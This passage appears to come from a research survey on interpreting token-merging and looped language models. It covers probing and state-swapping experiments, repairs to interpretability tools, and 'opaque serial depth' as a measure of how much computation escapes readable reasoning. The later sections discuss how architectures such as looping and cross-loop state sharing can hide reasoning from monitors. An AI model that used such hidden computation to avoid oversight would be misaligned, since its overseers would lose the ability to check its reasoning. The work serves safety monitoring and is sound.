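These results support reading text in larger units, but not merging architectures in particular, because the language model processed every token separately and the averaging happened afterward. The passages also had fixed lengths, so learned boundaries played no role. Even the shortest passages, at 32 tokens, were four times as long as an average DLCM segment at its highest target ratio. Features of that kind may not exist in a four-token phrase.

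Two further comparisons would connect these findings to merging models. The first would train autoencoders on an ordinary model's averages over segments, cut at DLCM's boundaries in one version and at fixed intervals in the other, to test whether learned boundaries produce segments that are easier to interpret. The second would keep DLCM's boundaries and compare the backbone's vectors with an ordinary model's averages, to test the architecture itself. The experiments on DLCM, H-Net and the Byte Latent Transformer described so far moved boundaries or compared losses and benchmark scores. They show where running the backbone helps, but not what a segment vector contains or whether people could name its features.

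### Reading models that repeat layers

Looped models create a different problem, because a state can change its format within each loop. Lu and colleagues decoded Huginn's states with both the logit lens and the model's own final blocks. After the first block of the loop, the logit lens returns mostly digits, while the final blocks return words such as "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth block, the final blocks recover digits and the logit lens fails. An analyst who used only one method would see the numbers appear and disappear with every loop. The team suggests that the fourth block's output is unusual because both the next loop and the final blocks have to use it.

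Lu and colleagues also looked for signs of step-by-step work. To calculate 2 × 3 + 1, a model might first represent 6 and then 7. The team tracked the intermediate and final results in 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, using the best decoding method for each block. Both results became likely early on, and the intermediate result didn't come first. But this is weak evidence that Huginn has no hidden steps, because it got only 19 percent of such problems right and the team didn't train probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a particular fact from a hidden state.

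In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a task where every intermediate step has a known answer. The model is given a shuffled list of links that join 16 numbered nodes in a ring, and has to follow the links for a given number of hops. If the links include 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. The team trained a probe for each hop at each layer and, from each probe's accuracy, subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

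In a model that ran four layers eight times, the nodes became readable one after another, at roughly one hop per loop. A model that ran eight layers four times fitted several hops into each loop. An ordinary transformer with 32 different layers also learned the task at a lower learning rate, but its intermediate nodes were mostly unreadable until about layer 25, and then all became readable within a few layers. On this task, looping made the computation easier to follow than in an ordinary model of the same depth.

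The ordinary model's nodes also became readable one after another, though at less regular intervals, when the team added a prediction loss at three of its intermediate layers. How a model is trained can therefore matter as much as whether its layers repeat.

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so the team also swapped hidden states between two prompts with the same ring but different starting nodes. In two of three training runs, a swap after the second loop or later always made the model give the other prompt's answer. In the third run, this took until the sixth loop.

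Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model uses the readable steps. The swap shows that the answer depends on the swapped state. But that state may also contain the starting node or an early version of the answer, and either could produce the same result.

Swapping states between prompts with different rings is a better test. If the state passes on only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the ring in its own prompt. It did so in one of five runs with eight loops and in none of the runs with sixteen. The evidence that people can read the steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model relies on them in that form.

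*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) reports a looped model whose intermediate steps stayed hidden. The 30-million-parameter model learned 2,000 facts about 200 invented entities, then answered questions that linked up to ten facts. The correct answer typically became the model's top prediction after one loop for one-fact questions and after four loops for ten-fact questions, so the model must have handled more than two facts per loop on average. The intermediate entities never became readable through the model's output layer, and the answer emerged abruptly in a single loop.

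This conflicts less with the results on the ring task than it seems to. Lam-Muir decoded states only through the output layer. In Sesodia and colleagues' experiments, the output layer tracked every hop in just one run at each number of loops tested, while trained probes succeeded in most runs. The tasks also differ, since the ring model finds its links in the prompt, whereas Lam-Muir's model has to recall facts from its parameters. Training probes on Lam-Muir's model would show whether the intermediate entities are missing from its states or just in a format that the output layer can't read.

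Lam-Muir's measurements also point to a problem with halting rules that wait for the raw hidden state to stop moving. After the correct answer appeared, the state kept moving, but about 96 percent of its squared movement was along its existing direction, so the vector mostly grew longer. The model rescales the state before predicting, which cancels this growth. Such a rule would therefore keep running loops after the prediction had settled, and the halting depth would overstate the question's difficulty.

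The most optimistic evidence comes from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, by Dilgren and Wiegreffe. They studied Coconut and CODI, two methods in which a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a word. On arithmetic problems, they checked whether the numbers from a correct solution appeared in order among the ten most likely words at each hidden step.

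For a small Coconut model, the search found the reference solution in 54 percent of the problems the model answered correctly. Allowing other valid solutions raised this to 65 percent, and allowing the search to take numbers from the question raised it to 93 percent. For the other three models, the figure was 65 to 71 percent with numbers from the question but 8 to 17 percent without them, so their hidden steps mostly contained results and not the numbers used to calculate them. As a control, the search also looked for solutions to unrelated problems, and it found them in at most 8 percent of cases.

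Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps without knowing the solution. They guessed a calculation from the decoded numbers, changed one of its inputs in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. In the small Coconut model, they recovered a full solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67 percent when it had to pass all three. With a larger base model, Coconut's share was up to 49 percentage points lower. The checks change the question rather than the hidden state, so they don't prove that the answer depends on the decoded steps.

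Coconut trains on written solutions. It starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces them one at a time with hidden ones, which could make the hidden steps resemble written ones. Huginn learned to loop during its original training, without written steps to replace, and its states are harder to decode. This difference may come more from how the models were trained than from looping.

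None of these experiments tests uneven computation directly, because they all used the same number of repeats for every token or hidden step.

| Model | What repeats | Does the number vary by token? |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, as Lu and colleagues tested it | Four blocks | No, sixteen loops |
| The ring models | All layers | No, fixed for each model |
| Lam-Muir's model | Four layers | No, the same number of loops for all tokens |
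| Coconut and CODI | The whole model | No, six hidden steps |
| ANIRA and AdaPonderLM | A shared block | Yes, a gate decides |

The experiments on models with halting gates mostly compared depths, losses and accuracy, so we don't know whether a token that stops after two loops is easier to decode than one that stops after six. We could find out by applying the ring task to a model with a gate. If the gate stopped as soon as the last node became readable, the depth at which it stopped would have a clear meaning.

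### Which tools need repair

#### Swapping states when boundaries move

Swapping a hidden state between two texts is one of the best ways to test a mechanism, but it assumes that the two states cover the same part of the text. In a merging model, changing one word can move the boundaries. Take this invented example from a model that has to answer the question "Where does Ana live?":

- "Ana moved | to Rome | in May"
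- "Ana moved to | Quito | in May"

Swapping in the second segment vector from the Quito text replaces "to Rome" with "Quito", which changes the city but also removes "to". If the Quito text had four segments instead, with "to" and "Quito" separate, swapping in its third vector would replace "in May" with "Quito".

The remedy is to give both texts the same boundaries and to measure the effect of moving them separately. The results might look like this:

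| Experiment | Probability of "Rome" | Probability of "Quito" |
|---|---|---|
| Rome text, unchanged | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Rome text with the Quito text's boundaries, no swap | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Swap, each text with its own boundaries | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Swap, both texts with the Rome text's boundaries | 0.08 | 0.85 |

In the second row, moving a boundary lowers the probability of "Rome" even though the city is the same, so the third row mixes two effects. The last row gives the clearest evidence that the segment vector encodes the city. Researchers should also check that the model still gives the right answer for the Quito text with its new boundaries, since it may handle unfamiliar boundaries badly.

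This works only if the two texts have the same number of tokens. Otherwise researchers can swap every vector between the last shared boundary before the edit and the first shared boundary after it. In DLCM they also have to replace the encoder states of the edited words, because the decoder receives those states separately and could still get "Rome" from them.

#### Decoding a vector that covers several tokens

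The logit lens can't be applied directly to a DLCM backbone vector. The lens predicts only one next token, whereas the vector helps to predict several. The vector is also twice as wide as the decoder's states, so it doesn't fit the model's output layer. One solution is to change the vector, run both the original and changed versions through the model's own decoder, and compare the predictions at every token that can use the vector. This resembles decoding Huginn's states through its final blocks.

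Probes can test for narrower information, such as whether a segment contains a negation or which of two names came first. Testing the order of names matters because averaging ignores order. If each token's state depended only on the token, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same average. But the encoder adds information about the preceding text to each token's state, so the order may survive averaging. The natural baseline is a probe of the same size on an ordinary transformer's average over the same words.

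Averaging also affects the length of a vector. The average of *n* unrelated vectors of equal length is about 1/√*n* times as long as each one, so an average of four is half as long. Hidden states have a lot in common, so their average shrinks less. Even so, a probe that seems to detect lists or computer code may be responding to the number of tokens in the segment. Testing the probe on segments with the same number of tokens would rule this out.

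#### Feature dictionaries with uneven errors

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a large collection of autoencoders for ordinary transformers. The autoencoders' reconstruction error is close to zero at the beginning of a text and rises quickly over the first few tokens.

In models with uneven computation, reconstruction error could also vary with segment length or the number of loops, and an average can hide this variation. If an autoencoder has an error of 0.10 on 95 percent of segments and 0.60 on the remaining 5 percent, its average error is 0.125. If the poorly reconstructed segments are the long ones, the features may be misleading for the unusual text that produces long segments.

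Researchers should therefore report the error separately for each segment length and number of loops. They should also put the reconstructed vectors back into the model and measure how much its predictions change, including those for later text.

#### Comparing tokens with different depths

Researchers can train a probe for loop 6 only on tokens that reach loop 6. If a gate sends mostly hard tokens that far, the probe's accuracy may drop between loops 2 and 6 because the tokens are harder, not because the states are less readable. Running every token to the maximum depth during the analysis gives each probe the same set of tokens. Researchers can then check separately whether the gate would have stopped a token before the information became readable.

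### Opaque serial depth

Even when decoding works, it shows only what researchers looked for. Researchers can estimate a model's opaque serial depth from its architecture alone. This depth is the length of the longest chain of computation without a readable step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a model's depth by breaking it down into elementary operations with at most two inputs and finding the longest chain. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9, with two steps for the first hidden layer, four for the second and three for the output.

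Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

*depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the hidden state and *S* is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the width adds only four steps per layer.

Merging tokens may make individual vectors harder to read, but the formula suggests that it hardly changes opaque depth. DLCM has 32 layers in total, the same as its baseline. For a text of 8,192 tokens with four tokens per segment, the formula gives about 2,400 hidden steps for DLCM and 2,370 for the baseline. This calculation leaves out the decoder's extra attention to segments.

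By contrast, a model that repeats all its layers *k* times before it writes a token is *k* times as deep. For models that vary the number of loops, Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice most important, but they also see value in the distribution of depths. A record of halting depths supplies that distribution, provided it lists the number of loops the model ran rather than the number the gate predicted.

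Which loops' states a token can attend to could matter far more than the number of loops. In a model that runs eight loops per token, the longest chain of computation is eight loops if each token can attend only to states from the same loop or an earlier one. But if a token in its first loop can attend to an earlier token's state from loop 8, it can continue where that token stopped. After a thousand tokens, the chain could be 8,000 loops long without passing through a written word. Sheffield and colleagues warn about a proposed version of Huginn's design that shares stored states across loops in this way. Models that fill in missing states for tokens that stopped early need checking for the same problem, although copying an early state forward for use in later loops does not cause it.

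Opaque depth measures what an architecture allows, and a trained model may not use all of it. Huginn, for example, got little benefit from most of its available depth on school mathematics problems without written working. Lu and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with 4 loops to 4.9 percent with 32, and didn't improve further with up to 256. With written working, it reached 24.9 percent under the same strict scoring.

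The result also depends on which steps count as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) analyzed a model that writes a block of text by revising it over many passes. If nobody can interpret what the model carries from one pass to the next, its opaque depth is up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the bound for a comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret what it carries, the bound falls to 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound.

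Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter standard. They count a step as readable only if the model produces text, or another medium that people understand, and learned to do so by imitating human examples. Decoding hidden vectors doesn't count, even when it succeeds, so DiffusionGemma has a high depth under their rule. They doubt that such decoding can fully replace written reasoning, and expect it to work less well as models grow. A strict rule is also easier to apply, because developers can calculate the depth before they train the model.

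However, this standard can miss a loss of readability. If training garbles a model's written reasoning, its depth stays the same because the model still writes words. Depth alone also can't explain why a model has become harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Sheffield paper, responding to reports that OpenAI's Astra used looping. He said that if the reports were true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

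The paper is more cautious. It notes that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Greater depth could be an important reason, but the cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers publish the depth of their models alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor their reasoning.
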